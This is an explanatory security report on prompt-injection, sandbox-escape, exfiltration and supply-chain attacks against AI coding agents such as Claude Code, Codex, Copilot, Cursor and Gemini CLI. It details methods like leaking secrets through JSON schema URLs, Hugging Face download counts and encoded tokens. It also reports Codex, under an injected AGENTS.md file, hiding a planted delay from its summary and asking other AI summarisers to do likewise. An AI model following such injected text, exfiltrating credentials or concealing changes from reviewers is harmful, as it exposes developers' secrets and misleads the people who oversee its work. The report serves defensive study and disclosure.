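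The same mistake keeps appearing in new products. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that an attacker's text could get agents to switch off their own sandbox. DeepSeek has since fixed the flaw.

### IDEsaster

In December 2025, Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws he had found over six months in AI-powered code editors and their extensions. He named them IDEsaster, after IDE (integrated development environment), a code editor with built-in tools. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, and 24 of the flaws had CVE identifiers at disclosure.

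Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) that he was most surprised to find several "universal attack chains" that affected "each and every AI IDE tested". This means that a few general methods worked, with some adaptation, on every product he tried, not that every product had all 30 flaws.

In these chains, outside text steers the model, the model uses a tool that needs no approval, and an ordinary editor feature then causes the harm. In the case below, the agent only edits a file, and the editor contacts the attacker's server.

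Many programs store data in a text format called JSON. A JSON file can include the web address of a schema, which is a description of the fields the file should contain. An editor can download the schema, underline mistakes and suggest field names. An attacker can use this convenience to steal data:

1. The agent reads text containing the attacker's instructions, for example in a project file.
2. It opens a file that contains a secret. Reading project files is part of its job.
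3. It writes a small JSON file whose schema address points to the attacker's server. The secret is part of the address.
4. The editor tries to download the schema so that it can check the new file.
5. The attacker's server records the requested address, and with it the secret. The server doesn't need to return a schema.

A developer who reviewed the edit would see a data file containing a long web address, which is not unusual. If she deleted the file after the editor had requested the schema, the attacker would already have the secret. Cursor fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-49150, in version 0.51.0.

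In this attack, the editor sends the network request and the agent never contacts the network. A sandbox around the agent's shell would not stop the request, because the editor runs outside it. Willison's trifecta test would also be easy to misapply, because the editor provides the third capability, external communication. Someone who looked only at the agent's tools would find untrusted content and private data but no way to send data out, and might conclude that the agent was safe.

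ClawBeat's *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) summarises a report by the security company Mindguard on a related leak in Kiro. Mindguard tested version 0.7.45 on Windows. The attack required a developer to open a malicious project and send the agent any message. The agent then read local data, wrote it into the editor's configuration and used an editor feature to trigger a network request. Amazon fixed the leak in version 0.8.140.

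### Why one flaw appears in many products

Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro started from the published source code of VS Code, and Copilot, Roo Code and Cline run inside VS Code. An editor feature that helps an attacker in one of these products is therefore likely to exist in the others. Zed and the JetBrains editors that host Junie have separate code, but their users expect similar conveniences.

Marzouk argues that the makers of these products left the underlying editor out of their threat models because its features had been there for years and seemed safe. Those features were reasonably safe when a person had to write the settings file, because their designers could assume that whoever edited the file wanted its effects. That assumption fails when an agent edits the file on a stranger's instructions.

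A fix for one product may not reach others that share the vulnerable feature. When Rehberger reported the Copilot flaw in 2025, he also warned Microsoft that the agent could write to the editor's task file. AWS published its advisory about the same file in Kiro in June 2026. An attacker who reads one vendor's advisory can try the same method on related products that haven't been patched.

Agents also share flaws through the programs below the editor. Most coding agents use Git, which records a project's history and can be configured to run other programs. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws through which a malicious project could run commands in seven agents. Four had no patch at publication. The attacker supplies the Git configuration with the project, so the agent doesn't have to write anything.

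Wiz, a cloud security company, found another weakness that several agents share, which involves symbolic links (files that redirect to other files). A malicious project can include a link that looks like one of its own settings files but redirects to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. If the agent edits the apparent settings file, it changes the sensitive one. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that this worked in six assistants and that Wiz found no evidence of real attacks.

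In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as a link to Claude's own settings, but the approval prompt mentioned only an edit to the project's settings. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before showing the buttons to accept or reject it, a year after Cursor had fixed a similar problem.

Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. The second reason is weak because the user had approved an edit to a different file from the one Claude Code changed. Current versions of Claude Code do determine where a link leads.

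The write-then-load pattern can also defeat a sandbox that works as designed. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes findings by Pillar Security in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In each case the agent stayed inside its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside it later ran. Google gave its two findings a lower severity.

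Pillar also found that Codex allowed one Git command by name because it normally only displays information, even though some of its options can make changes. Allowing a command by name can therefore permit much more than the name suggests. OpenAI fixed the problem in version 0.95.0.

### A repository with nothing malicious in it

All of these attacks leave something for a reviewer to find, such as a hidden instruction or a changed settings file. Researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) built an attack that leaves much less. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) dates their demonstration with Claude Code to 25 June 2026. Combining the accounts by eWeek, OffSeq's *0DIN* and Open Source For You, it runs as follows:

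1. A developer asks the agent to download an unfamiliar public project and get it running.
2. The agent follows the project's setup notes and installs the packages they require.
3. One package, which the attacker designed to fail, stops with an error and suggests a command that will initialise it.
4. The agent runs that command to clear the error.
5. The command fetches a text record from the attacker's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates website names into network addresses, and runs what the record contains.
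6. The developer's machine connects to the attacker and gives him a shell with her privileges.

In the attack described in SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*, the harmful commands sit in a DNS record, where a scan of the repository will not find them. According to the article, the repository contains no malicious instructions or code. That is true only in a narrow sense, since some program in the chain must contain the code that fetches the record and runs it. The attacker can also change the record at any time and could, for instance, keep it harmless until reviewers stop checking.

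None of the agent's steps was clearly a mistake. The developer asked it to download the project and set it up. Installing packages from strangers is risky, but software development depends on it, and she could hardly have expected the agent to refuse.

If any step exceeded the agent's authority, it was probably running the suggested command. Under a distinction drawn by Fu and colleagues, a package may report that it needs initialising, but only the developer can decide what runs on her machine. But she had asked the agent to get the project working, and many legitimate packages need an initialisation step, so her request can reasonably be read as covering the command. It did not cover giving a stranger control of her computer, but nothing in the command's name showed that it would do this.

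A careful human developer might well have typed the same command. Someone very careful would have read the code behind it first and noticed that it ran text from a DNS record. That would have been suspicious whatever the record contained, because legitimate installers have little reason to run commands from there. Few people read setup code this closely, mostly because it is tedious.

An agent that runs a stranger's code without reading it may be making a mistake, and it has less of an excuse than a person because it can read a short script in seconds. But this standard is hard to apply consistently, because projects often install dozens of packages, each with its own dependencies, and an attacker can move the suspicious step into one of those.

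The careful developer might also have done better to try the unfamiliar project in a disposable virtual machine with no credentials on it. In the demonstration, Claude Code ran with her own privileges. That choice, which was hers or her employer's, determined how much the attacker gained.

Open Source For You blames the agent's automatic error recovery, which runs the suggested fix without waiting for permission. A person who hits an unexpected error may stop to question the package. But an approval prompt would probably have added little protection, because it would have shown the developer an ordinary initialisation command, not the text it was about to fetch.

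The error message counts as an injection, even though legitimate packages produce the same kind of message. The demonstration needs no conventional vulnerability, as OffSeq notes, so a patch to Claude Code could not simply remove the flaw. The attack would work equally well on a person who followed the package's advice, and it could still work on a model trained to resist malicious instructions.

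## What the agent's environment exposes

The attacker in 0DIN's demonstration gained access to everything the developer's account could open on her laptop. The same mistake by the same model would have exposed little worth stealing if the machine had held no credentials.

Coding agents run in three settings, and each exposes something different. The table shows typical arrangements, which owners can change. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to pass keys to the program.

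| | Developer's laptop | Cloud container | CI runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Whatever the developer has set, often including API keys | Those the service sets, and those the owner adds for the agent | The workflow's secrets, often including the key that pays for the model |
| Stored tokens | Logins for GitHub, package registries and other services | A token for the session, usually limited to one repository | The workflow's access token |
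| Cloud keys | Her own, possibly with access to live systems | None, unless someone adds them or the host supplies a default account | Deployment keys, if the same job also releases software |
| Internal networks | The office network, and services that accept connections only from her machine | Usually none | None on a runner that GitHub hosts; the company's network if the company runs its own |
| Other repositories | Every one her account can open | Usually none | Whatever the workflow's tokens cover, sometimes including private ones |

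A developer's laptop usually exposes the most, because her account accumulates logins over years and few of them relate to the agent's task. Straiker's *Coding Agents* reports that 36% of successful attacks in the security company's own tests reached remote code execution on the developer's machine. That figure excludes failed attacks, so it isn't the probability that an attack will get that far.

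A cloud container usually holds much less, and the service may delete it after the session. But deleting it doesn't revoke a key that someone has already copied, and a single stolen token can be enough to cause harm. The RoguePilot attack, for example, leaked a repository's token from a Codespaces environment. The host can also supply credentials the user never requested. According to a roundup by ClawdBytes (2026), default credentials on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, gave access to customers' data and Google's own store of software packages.

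A CI runner may hold only two or three credentials, but if those let an attacker change or publish the project, everyone who installs it is at risk. Some runners also share a build cache with more privileged workflows. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he had stolen CI secrets from the vendors' own repositories, with the agents in their default configurations. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a stranger could start such an attack by opening a single issue.

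### Permission and reach

A permission is a rule about which tool calls the harness will carry out. An agent's reach is everything that its process and any programs it starts can access. The harness enforces permissions, but the operating system mostly determines reach, based on the account a program runs under. A maintainer who lets her agent run the test suite without a sandbox also lets the test program read her private keys, because it runs under her account.

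When Isbarov and colleagues attacked live CI runners, two obvious ways to steal the workflow's token failed. Reading it from an environment variable failed because the sandbox had removed the variable, and sending data to an outside server failed because the network rules blocked the connection. But the Codex sandbox let the agent read the project's Git folder, where the checkout step had left a copy of the token, and the agent could publish what it found in its review comment. The agent had permission to use the shell in every case, so what the attacker gained depended on what the shell could reach.

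An attacker can steal at most what the agent can reach, and permissions affect how much of that the attacker gets. Isbarov and colleagues stopped the thefts in their tests by restricting the agent's tools, so permissions are worth tightening. But a rule about commands has to anticipate every command that could read a secret. Keeping the secret out of the agent's environment avoids this problem.

An agent's output can also affect what happens outside its own process. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two patterns in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, a stranger's text gets into the agent's prompt. In the prompt-to-script pattern, the attacker influences the model's output, which then passes into a script that runs later in the workflow. Even an agent with no tools can do damage this way, because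 the later script uses its own privileges when it acts on what the agent wrote. An owner who checked only the agent's permissions would miss this risk.

Wang and colleagues built a program that traces untrusted text through a workflow and ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI agents, from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities, and they confirmed 496 of these as exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker. At most about 3.7% of the workflows therefore had a confirmed vulnerability. The program may have missed others. The 95.6% precision they report is the share of flagged cases they confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many were missed.

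### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack on three vendors' GitHub agents that depends almost entirely on what the agents can access. He first found it in Anthropic's agent, then tested others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name is a play on "command and control", the term for the servers through which attackers direct malware. This attack needs no such server, because the attacker writes to the agent on GitHub and the agent publishes the stolen credentials there.

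ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, from which these details come.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker writes | The title of a pull request | The title of an issue and comments under it | A hidden HTML comment in an issue |
| What starts the agent | The pull request | The issue or a comment | A developer who assigns the issue to Copilot |
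| What leaks | The Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | The Gemini API key | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens |
| Where the attacker collects it | The agent's review comment or the workflow log | A public comment on the issue | A file in the agent's pull request |
| Bounty paid | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

Anthropic's tool reviews pull requests for security flaws. It pasted each pull request's title directly into the prompt, started Claude without restricting its tools, and passed Claude all of its own environment variables. Guan wrote a title that appeared to end the pull request's description and begin new instructions. Claude then listed the running processes and their environment variables, which included the keys, and the tool posted the result as a security finding. The output also went into the workflow log, where an attacker could collect it without leaving anything in the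 pull request's discussion.

The Gemini attack took several messages. Google's workflow put an issue's title, body and comments into the prompt, with the comments near the end. The attackers opened an issue with injected instructions in the title, then added comments that pressed the agent further until it posted its own API key publicly.

Copilot was harder to attack, because GitHub had built three defences into the environment in addition to whatever the model itself would refuse. All three failed:

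1. The first defence removed sensitive environment variables from the shell that Copilot used. But the program that had started the shell still had them, as did an MCP server running beside it, and a command in the shell could read the variables of both.
2. The second scanned Copilot's changes for secrets before they left the machine. It looked for the characters with which GitHub's tokens begin, so the agent only had to encode the tokens first.
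3. The third was a firewall that allowed connections only to approved sites. GitHub was one of them, since Copilot has to deliver its work there.

The agent committed the encoded list of processes as a file in its pull request, and Guan downloaded and decoded it. Four of the credentials came from the MCP server's process.

The first defence is the clearest case of confusing what a process is allowed to access with what it can access. GitHub had decided that the shell should not have the tokens, but the shell could still get them. Of the other two defences, one worked only if the attacker sent a token in its usual form, and the other only if the attacker sent it to an unusual place.

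The developer who assigned the issue saw only an innocent debugging request. GitHub now filters HTML comments, which should stop the hidden version of this attack, but a visible request worded as a debugging step could still get through.

Two things limit how many projects the attack threatens. The first is that GitHub normally withholds secrets from outsiders' pull requests, so the attack on Claude's reviewer needs a workflow that supplies them anyway, or an attacker who already has access to the repository. That rule doesn't apply to issues, which the Gemini attack used. The second is that the model may refuse. When Isbarov and colleagues tried to steal a token through the text of an issue, every Claude and Gemini model they tested refused. Their workflows and wording differed from Guan's, but his success doesn't show that current models would follow his text.

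Guan calls this the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major vendors' agents. The pattern itself was already known from a December 2025 Aikido Security report, cited by Isbarov and colleagues, which showed that strangers could hijack AI workflows through pull requests and issues. Guan adds the most on Copilot, explaining why each extra defence failed.

### How the three vendors responded

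Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the company asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub tokens, raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 when Guan confirmed that it could, and paid him in November. Anthropic added a warning to the tool's documentation but published no advisory and assigned no CVE. Many organisations find outdated software by matching it against CVE records, so those that had pinned their workflows to an older version had no automatic way to learn of the problem.

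Anthropic also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which is a fair description of a reviewer meant for trusted colleagues' code. But that doesn't explain why the reviewer needed unrestricted tools and a copy of every environment variable. Anthropic could have restricted both without making the model harder to fool.

Anthropic changed one permission, blocking the command that Guan had used to list processes. Guan points out that another ordinary command reads the same information, because the keys are still in the same place. He recommends listing the few tools, secrets and network destinations that an agent needs and denying it everything else.

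GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling the behaviour a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then sent GitHub the filtering code he had recovered from Copilot's program, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this behaviour. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, but described the exposure as a known consequence of its design and said it was still "actively exploring" further restrictions. Google accepted the Gemini report and paid the largest bounty. Guan doesn't mention a specific fix from Google in his account.

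### Getting a secret out

After an agent reads a key, the attacker still has to exfiltrate it. Exfiltration is a separate step in the exploit chain and can fail even when the read succeeds.

A firewall that blocks unknown destinations can still let data leak through the sites it allows. Copilot's firewall worked as intended, but the tokens leaked through GitHub, the one site the agent had to use. Anyone can open a GitHub account and read public pages there, so allowing the site gives every attacker with an account a way to receive stolen data. An allowlist can't prevent this because it checks only where a request goes, not who can see that it arrived.

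Claude Code's CVE-2026-54316 went much further, because the attacker didn't need to receive any text. WebFetch, Claude Code's tool for reading web pages, had a list of sites it could visit without asking. The list included all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that WebFetch could therefore visit any address on the site without a prompt, including files in an attacker's repository.

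Fetching a file from Hugging Face can send information out, because Hugging Face counts each fetch as a download and the repository's owner can watch the count. An attacker can prepare several files, give each one a meaning, and use an injected instruction to tell Claude Code which to fetch. The attacker then reads the message by seeing which counts rise. In the simplest version, each file conveys one yes or no, so a long key takes many fetches. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* notes that the channel could carry any file or environment variable that Claude Code could access.

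The approval also overrode the owner's restrictions on the agent's tools, so an owner who had left web access off the list of tools allowed in a CI runner was still exposed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium and lists versions from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163 as affected. That rating is reasonable for the flaw alone, since an attacker can't use it to steal anything until an injection has steered the model and the agent has found a secret. As the last step in a chain, though, it could matter as much as a critical flaw. SC Media reports that Novee's researchers demonstrated it after an earlier attack in which instructions hidden in an issue ran code on the runner.

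Flaws in Claude Code's lists of approved actions had made data leaks possible before. In August 2025, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) described a list of supposedly safe commands that was broad enough for an attacker to read a file and send its contents over the network without a confirmation prompt. CVE-2026-24052, disclosed in February 2026, was a flaw in how Claude Code checked for trusted websites. Corgea's *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* explains that the program checked only whether an address began with a trusted name, so an attacker could pass the check by registering a longer name with the same beginning. Anthropic sent users a fix through automatic updates.

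The February flaw was a coding error that a correct comparison fixes. The Hugging Face flaw is harder to avoid because the check worked and the approved site was real and reputable. Approving one publisher's documentation pages is much safer than approving a site where strangers can publish and see who visits. But a request to those pages can still carry data in its address, as in the JSON schema attack on Cursor, and leak it if the attacker can see the request.

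### Gemini CLI: commands that ran before the sandbox

A sandbox limits reach only from the moment it starts. Gemini CLI had a flaw, CVE-2026-12537, that let an outsider's commands run on the CI host before then. It affected headless mode, in which the program runs with nobody present to answer questions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) traces it to the part of Gemini CLI that launches the sandbox container. Together with Google's advisory, that gives the following sequence:

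1. An outsider submits a change that includes a file of environment variables for Gemini CLI.
2. The workflow copies the change onto the runner and starts Gemini CLI.
3. Gemini CLI trusts the folder automatically and loads the outsider's file.
4. It builds the command that will start the sandbox, without neutralising special characters in the values from that file.
5. Part of a value runs as a separate command on the runner itself.

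The sandbox that would have confined that command did not exist yet. The attack also didn't have to persuade the model of anything, so a model that refused every injection would not have stopped it. Claude Code's trust dialogs, which appeared too late, had the same weakness.

The exploit combined two mistakes. Handling special characters properly would have stopped this particular command, while refusing to load an outsider's configuration before the sandbox was running would have contained both the command and any similar undiscovered bug in the same startup code. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reproduces the advisory, in which Google says that headless mode had automatically trusted folders in order to load their configuration. This avoided asking maintainers a question when nobody was there to answer, but it gave a stranger's pull request the same trust as the owner's own project.

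Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security both reported the problem, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208*. Google published its advisory on 24 April 2026, and the CVE number followed two months later. The fix is in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and in version 0.1.22 of the GitHub workflow tool built on it. The workflow tool normally fetches the latest Gemini CLI automatically, so the projects most likely to remain exposed are those that had pinned Gemini CLI to a specific version.

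OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 10.0 on version 3 of the standard scale, while INCIBE lists 7.8 on that version and 10.0 on version 4. The highest score fits a public project whose workflow runs Gemini CLI on pull requests from any stranger. It overstates the danger to a developer who runs the program on her own code, since Google says the flaw affected only headless use.

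After the fix, headless mode no longer trusts a folder by default. The Hacker News (2026) reports that maintainers whose workflows relied on the old behaviour must now review them and configure trust themselves. Maintainers can know where the files come from, but they may still trust a folder they shouldn't. A maintainer whose workflow stops working after the update may mark the folder as trusted just to get it running again, even though the workflow checks out strangers' changes.

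Early commands are a problem on laptops too. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* describes GitSpawn, an attack it attributes to Manifold Security. In this attack, a malicious project exploits the Git commands that a terminal agent usually runs at launch. The project's code then runs with all the developer's privileges, so the attacker gets everything in the first column of the table before the developer has typed a request.

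## How an attack persists and spreads

An attack persists if it can act again after the session in which it began, and it spreads if it reaches other people or machines. Either can happen without the other. A poisoned settings file may affect a single laptop for months, while a key stolen in one brief session may let the attacker publish code that thousands of people install. Deleting the cloud container where an attack began ends the attack only if nothing the attacker wrote or stole has already left the container.

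A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A plugin can bundle skills with tools and automatic commands. An attack can persist or spread through skills and plugins, as well as through instruction files, agent memory and published packages.

| Carrier | How it persists | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | The harness loads the file at each new session | If someone commits the file, everyone who copies the project gets it |
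| Agent memory (notes the harness saves between sessions) | The harness puts the notes back into the context | Usually it doesn't, unless several people share the memory |
| Installed plugins and skills | They stay active until someone removes them | Through marketplaces, automatic updates and copied repositories |
| Published packages | A project keeps installing the packages it depends on | Every machine that installs the package may run its code |

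SentinelOne, a security company, compares a malicious plugin to a compromised package manager, because the plugin's skills stay available and keep influencing the agent in later sessions. Attacks can also persist without a plugin. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* lists persistent prompt injection as the main risk that researchers demonstrated in Codex, and reports that OpenAI has released mitigations.

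An attack can also move from a software package into the settings of a developer's tools. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes malware from the Shai-Hulud family of worms, which are self-copying programs that spread through software packages. Some of it adds an automatic command to Claude Code's settings or a task to VS Code's. Even if the developer then removes the infected package, the command still runs when she next starts a Claude Code session, and the task still runs when she next opens the folder in VS Code.

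### A dependency that writes the agent's instructions

In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, used a package to plant an instruction file. The team wrote a small program that printed a greeting using a library they had made malicious. They gave the project to Codex in an isolated environment without internet access and asked it to change the greeting.

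1. While Codex worked on the task, the build step ran the library's code.
2. The library checked for an environment variable that Codex sets. Without it, the library behaved normally, so an ordinary developer would have noticed nothing.
3. When it found the variable, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project.
4. Codex took the file as the project's guidance and added a five-minute delay to the start of the program.
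5. As the file instructed, Codex kept the delay out of its summary. It also added a code comment asking any AI model that summarised the pull request to do the same.

The comment could carry the attack from one agent to another, since a summarising model would read it along with the code. Git wasn't tracking the AGENTS.md file, so it would disappear with the environment unless someone committed it. The delay would become part of the project once a maintainer merged the pull request. A reviewer would see the delay by reading the changed lines, but could miss it by relying on the summary.

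### What the attacker gains from the agent

NVIDIA acknowledges that the attacker could already run code in this test, because the project used the attacker's library. According to a summary on NVIDIA's page, labelled as AI-generated, OpenAI replied that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. On that view, the problem lies in the dependency and Codex needs no fix.

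OpenAI is right about the harm that NVIDIA demonstrated. The program calls the library every time it prints the greeting, so the attacker could have put the five-minute wait in the library itself and slowed the program down wherever it ran, without Codex or an instruction file.

The reply is less convincing when the agent can do something that the dependency can't. The library had no internet access and so no obvious way to send anything out of the test environment, but Codex's pull request leaves that environment by design. Many dependencies also run only during testing and don't ship with the product. If one of them gets the agent to change the product's code, the change ships to users and remains after the maintainer removes the dependency.

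The agent can also hide the change better than a library can. If a library edits the source files directly, the agent might notice an unexplained edit and report it. When the agent makes the edit itself, the change appears under a trusted tool's name with a misleading description. The agent can also adapt written instructions to the project, so the attacker can ask for a weakness in whatever login code the agent finds without having seen that code.

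How much an attacker gains by controlling the agent depends on where the agent runs. On a laptop without a sandbox, a malicious package usually runs under the same developer account as the agent, so controlling the agent gives the attacker little extra access. In a locked-down container, the agent may be the attacker's only way to submit code to the maintainers.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

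A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that points to the repositories where plugins are stored. The owner of a repository can change its contents after a reviewer has approved them. To keep users from installing unreviewed changes, a marketplace can pin a plugin to one commit, a recorded snapshot of the code identified by a 40-character hash. The agent should install only that snapshot.

On 17 September 2026, *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned commit without checking what they received, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code while the agent still reported the reviewed version.

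*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains how a tool can install a different commit from the one it was pinned to. In Git, a branch is a named line of development, and its name can look exactly like a commit's hash. When the two match, Git chooses the branch. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but could then switch to a different branch because of a similar confusion over names. One line of code fixes the problem by comparing the installed commit with the pinned one and stopping if they differ.

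Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' release notes and found no CVE or vendor advisory.

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | The release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August | The list of changes includes the new check |
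| GitHub Copilot | None found by late September | GitHub replied that its site blocks such branch names |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the program and directs users to Antigravity |

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moves the pin to a newer commit, the agent repeats the unchecked step, and the attacker's code can replace a plugin that has worked properly for months. The marketplace still has to move the pin, but an attacker could probably prompt this by submitting a harmless update.

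AIR's headline says the flaw affected millions of agents, but the attack probably couldn't have reached many of them. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the attack on the other three agents needs a plugin hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own server. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' reply to GitHub that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. That makes Copilot's missing check a real flaw, but it doesn't show how many people have installed such a plugin.

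AIR built working exploits for all four agents. It cites two of its own earlier studies as evidence that attackers could get control of a plugin's repository in practice. In one, its researchers published a malicious skill that reached more than 26,000 agents. In the other, they counted 925 skills, in active use on 134,000 agents, whose maintainers had lost control of the repositories. AIR's summary is unclear about whether criminals or the researchers had taken over those repositories, so the figure is weak evidence of real attacks. AIR also sells its own plugin marketplace, which it says was not affected.

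A pinned MCP server's dependencies can change even when nobody is attacking it. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server at the security company Corelight whose configuration named one exact release. Over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, because the pin covered the server's own code but not the packages it depended on. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version. Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them could pull in new dependencies in a similar way. A hijacked package that is online for only an hour could therefore reach a machine whose owner believes nothing has changed.

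### ClawHavoc and other malicious skills

Plugin4Shell gets past a review, but many marketplaces publish skills that nobody has reviewed. In early 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw users (Koi, 2026). It classified 341 as malicious and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped analyse the skills, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding.

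The ClawHavoc skills looked like ordinary tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets or summarising videos. Their documentation claimed that users first had to install another program, which was malware that recorded keystrokes on Windows and Atomic Stealer on a Mac. Atomic Stealer is commercial malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Koi describes users following these instructions themselves, so the attack could work without any injection into the model.

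Three of the other six malicious skills also relied on the user to install something, a fake authentication program. The other three did not. Two contained working search tools with a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the machine during a normal search. The third posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored configuration, which can include keys, to an outside address.

By 16 February 2026, Koi had raised its count of malicious skills from 341 to 824. ClawHub had meanwhile grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Koi reported the original 341 to ClawHub for removal. Both counts are of listings, and Koi doesn't say how many people had installed the original 341.

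Other counts differ widely. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. A later study of nearly 100,000 skills, cited by Trent, confirmed only 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. The studies cover different marketplaces and periods and may have set different standards of proof, so they don't establish a general rate. A single campaign can also greatly affect a count, as ClawHavoc accounted for 335 of Koi's first 341 findings.

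A later campaign directly targeted Claude Code users. According to Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe*, an attacker copied nine popular skills in July 2026, kept them working, and added a hidden Windows program that installed a password stealer. Installing or using a fake plugin started the program. The malware then scheduled itself to restart with the computer, so it could run without Claude Code.

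AIR counted 487 contaminated GitHub repositories in this campaign. The attacker's account has disappeared, but 413 copies of its repositories were still online in late November. Five of the fakes had appeared among GitHub's trending projects with 2,482 stars, which AIR thinks the attacker probably bought. One was still listed in Vercel's skills.sh directory with passing results from three security scanners.

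### Amazon Q and Nx: malware that calls the agent

In the NVIDIA test, the library used Codex to get a change into the project. In two 2025 incidents, attackers wrote programs that called an AI agent as one more tool on the victim's machine.

In July 2025, an attacker added a malicious prompt to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant. According to AWS's security bulletin, the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to put code into the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process then sent it to users in version 1.84.0. The prompt instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from running, and it replaced the release with version 1.85.0.

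In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of packages for Nx, a JavaScript build tool, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. A script that ran during installation collected credentials and looked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts switched off and asked it to list files likely to contain keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then posted the stolen data in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. Wiz later reported that attackers had used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

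In both attacks, the attacker's program started the agent directly, so the harness received the request as if the user had made it. The attacker didn't need to trick the agent into treating a document as an instruction, so filtering web pages and issues would not have helped. A model could still refuse an openly harmful request.

OpenAI's argument applies much better to these incidents than to a locked-down container. The Nx script already ran under the developer's account and could have searched her files without an agent. The agent saved the attackers from writing a search for every kind of secret, and a malware scanner may be less likely to flag a plain-English request than search code. The attackers would have stolen many of the same credentials without these conveniences.

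### How far the attacks travelled

According to Trent, the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026 that an attacker had hijacked an active coding assistant session at a software company. The assistant recommended a poisoned package from PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Once installed, the package stole GitHub tokens, repository secrets and source code. The attacker then released the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories and poisoned one of its own packages, causing a second infection.

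| Case | What happened outside a test | What the agent contributed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's library | Nothing; NVIDIA simulated the attack | It changed the code and omitted the change from its summary |
| Plugin4Shell | AIR demonstrated it with its own exploits | It installed code without checking it against the pin |
| ClawHavoc | Attackers published hundreds of malicious skills; the number of victims is unknown | Its marketplace distributed the skills |
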